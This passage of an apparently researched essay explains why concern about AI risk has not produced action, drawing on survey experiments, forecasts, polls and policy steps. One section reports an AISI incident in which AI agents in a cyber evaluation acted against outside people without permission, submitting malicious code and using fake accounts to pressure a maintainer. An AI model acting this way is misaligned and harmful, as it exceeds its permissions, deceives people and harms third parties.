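| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 per year | 4.2 times | 6.7 times |
| δ = 0.90, with or without present bias | 7.4 times | 36 times |

Hardisty and Weber's respondents discounted a parking fine by 6% a year. At that rate, a harm two years away would carry roughly three times the weight of the same harm 21 years away.

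How likely people think a harm is can affect their concern more than how soon they expect it. If someone raises their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 20%, the expected harm grows tenfold whatever their discount rate. Predicting an early date can even reduce concern if it makes the whole forecast harder to believe.

### Warnings that AI will soon take jobs

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read forecasts that "transformative AI" could replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group read no forecast. Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income,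 limits on automation or spending on retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the group that read none, but they wanted the same policies.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry on its own. Discounting cannot explain this, especially since many respondents would have retired by then. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the later date more credible. With an annual discount factor (δ) of 0.97, a job loss in 2060 had a weight of 0.33 in 2024, compared with 0.94 for one in 2026. Someone who believed the 2026 forecast only about a third as much as the 2060 one should therefore have found them equally worrying. However, a significant result for 2060 and not for 2026 doesn't prove that the later date worried people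 more.

The forecasts also barely changed when respondents expected people to lose their jobs. So the experiment is good evidence that quoting an early date has little effect, but weaker evidence about how people would react if they believed the date. Similarly, Van Valkengoed and colleagues found that making the danger of climate change feel closer doesn't reliably lead to more action.

Many Americans may already have thought that powerful AI was close. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a survey in which the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two years, and 63% of respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Respondents may have had very different systems in mind, but few seem to have dismissed powerful AI as a distant concern.

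### Present harms and extinction

Critics often complain that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risk, meaning the danger of AI causing a catastrophe for humanity. Others read headlines about AI's present problems or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

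The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

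In that third experiment, participants rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm, and less likely to cause it, than present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. But they thought the two kinds of harm would have about the same impact if they happened. People probably do consider extinction worse than misinformation. The rating scale may partly explain the result, since someone who gives misinformation a 9 has little room to rate extinction higher.

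The lower ratings for likelihood are more informative, but Hoes and Gilardi asked about the next ten years, so a low rating could come from someone who thinks the danger is imaginary or from someone who expects it in 2050.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the warnings about AI most likely to get people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic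 groups.

This method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme would have come last even if all six had persuaded people to act. With only three messages per theme, the wording of a single message can also affect a theme's score. One about an AI therapist who "made me doubt what's even real" lowered the score for mental health, and something similar could have happened to existential risk.

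Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to build public pressure for AI regulation, think warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an unprecedented danger with their own lives. The message test did not measure any of these tendencies. A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely, which fits the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and several polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite.

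A winning message may not lead to action either. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw losing their own job as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Menon and Zhang's participants also became more concerned about unemployment without wanting different policies. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. Searches measure only curiosity, but this pattern suggests that people respond more to a harm they can picture happening to someone in their family.

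### How soon forecasters expect powerful AI

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

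The main evidence Lifland and colleagues use is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. An error that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but also to be cautious about the next one.

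AI has progressed more slowly than the group's earlier predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this to about 75%. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that both men moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

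A larger panel gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen before 2039, or roughly 20% overall.

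The disagreement is wider than the gap between these dates, because beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating professionals at the 90th percentile. But LEAP collected its answers in April and May 2026, before the acceleration that changed Lifland and colleagues' minds. Some of the panel's short-term forecasts also looked cautious almost immediately. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

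For a society, a date of 2028 rather than 2047 changes the time available to act more than the weight given to the harm. At a δ of 0.97, the earlier date raises that weight by a factor of 1.8. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate would be ready 15 years before 2047, but about three years too late for 2028. Someone who believes the earlier date may also live differently, as Soares does by not saving for retirement.

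### A visible warning without a disaster

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. It had run one challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*, an AI agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet without permission, though nobody was harmed. In the most serious case, AISI (2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

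AISI published its findings a week after discovering the incident, and ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reported them the next day. Anthropic had disclosed similar problems of its own, and by September its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) listed four tests in which Anthropic models had broken into outside systems.

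The danger was no longer purely theoretical, but the incident was the kind of disputable sign Yudkowsky had in mind when he argued that AI would have no fire alarm. People could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it was a reason to slow AI development. Someone who fears losing control of AI can point out that agents targeted strangers without permission. Someone less worried can reply that AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some of their safety filters, that 112 of the 122 runs produced no such behavior, and that the institute contained the problem within about an hour of finding it.

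### What Americans told pollsters

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, about seven weeks after AISI disclosed the incident. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

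Respondents can call something important without giving anything up, and about as many people said the same about protecting workers. Those who answer "too fast" may also want anything from more safety tests to a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A legislator who read these polls could feel fairly confident about voting for safety standards, but much less confident about voting to outlaw superintelligence.

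Concern about AI has grown mainly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

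Conservatives saw the same three years of AI progress as liberals, but their worry did not increase, so shorter timelines and visible warnings don't seem to be enough to alarm people. Many people may follow politicians they trust on this issue. President Trump opposes slowing AI development, which could reassure his supporters and alarm his opponents. The polls are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

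### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

| Step | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its commitments to pause on its own | February | Voluntary commitment, withdrawn |
| US executive order on government access to new models | June | Voluntary |
| US export-control action against two Anthropic models | 12 June to 1 July | Binding, but temporary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Proposed |
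| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November | Voluntary |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal for a global framework | 23 November | Proposed |

The American government has done more than its official policy suggests. The June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said this was not a licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. In early November, officials would not give details of how the framework operates, according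 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge how much safety it adds.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stricter rules in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Congress has not passed it. By November, Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecaster who expects such AI soon, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

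International agreements have required little of the countries and companies that signed them. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call, promising to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight, though his appeal isn't binding.

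Companies can also abandon voluntary promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, cited this decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

### Postponement and low priority

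If governments agree that AI needs limits but are procrastinating, they should be more willing to accept rules that start next year than rules that start today. The UN appeal's one-year deadline fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence of present bias because diplomats also need time to negotiate.

People should also be less likely to procrastinate if they expect the danger sooner. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent 5 units of harm, spread evenly over 20 years. Each year of delay then allows 0.25 units of harm. An official with a β of 0.7 who expects to act next year will wait, because she accepts any harm from delay below 0.43 units (ignoring δ). If the same harm were spread over two years, a year's delay would allow 2.5 units, and she would act at once. With a β of 0.9, she would accept only 0.11 units and would act at once in both cases. So present bias might explain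 why someone who expects AI to become dangerous over several decades keeps putting off precautions. It is a poor explanation for inaction by anyone who accepts Lifland and colleagues' dates.

Many people who are worried about AI may care more about other things. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey in which about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. People may have come to care more about AI since then, as the data centres that run it became a prominent issue in major races before the 2026 American midterm elections.

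Worried voters also have no obvious party to support. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A politician who expects to win few votes by acting on AI has little reason to upset a powerful industry, even if most of her constituents would approve.

### Competition and money

Fear of losing to a rival can stop people from acting even when they take the danger seriously. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears China will gain an advantage, and that leaders of companies developing the most powerful models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

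A company that cares about the risk but fears its competitors would refuse to stop alone but welcome a rule that stops everyone. Anthropic's decision to give up its unilateral commitments, while industry leaders called for a general slowdown, fits this prediction. A company that cared little about the risk would have no reason to want such a rule. However, an executive can call for regulation without expecting to get it, so support for a specific law would be better evidence than a public statement.

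Competition with China seems to matter less to the public than to the president. Just under half of adults considered it a very important aim for AI policy, while eight in ten said the same of human control. But voters might not accept falling behind China if a slowdown led to it, and the poll did not ask them to choose between the two aims.

AI companies also have a lot of money at stake. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so the company needs to keep growing quickly. Stopping work on better models would make that harder.

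Trippenbach and colleagues also mention several super PACs (American campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums) whose backers want to elect legislators opposed to AI regulation. AI companies, like the 100 firms facing a costly safety rule, have far more at stake than the average voter.

Money and competition are hard to separate as reasons for opposing limits, because a company that slows down loses customers to its rivals. A binding agreement between the United States and China might remove the fear of falling behind, but it would not compensate investors for lower sales. If companies still opposed limits after such an agreement, money would be the more likely reason.

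### Real disagreement about the risk

Some people oppose a pause because they don't think the danger justifies one. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out such a view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

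An official who agrees with them and votes against a ban is disagreeing with its supporters about what is likely to happen, not procrastinating or discounting the future more than they do. Well-informed people can disagree about this by decades, as the gap between Lifland and colleagues' forecasts and LEAP's shows.

Disagreement is a less convincing explanation for the lack of measures that both sides could support. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want institutional reform, and they consider society's ability to withstand AI-related harm the most neglected defence. Better protection against cyberattacks would be useful whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or never. And 86% of Americans support independent safety standards, though many of them presumably disagree about extinction risk. So disagreement probably explains the lack of a pause better than the lack of binding standards, for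 which competition, money and low priority seem more important.

Ordinary political delay may also account for some of the gap. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the thinning of the ozone layer. If governments took as long to respond to AISI's incident report, they would reach an agreement in December 2028. That would be about two decades before AGI on LEAP's median dates, but on Lifland and colleagues' forecast, AI might by then have been better than the top human experts for a year or more.
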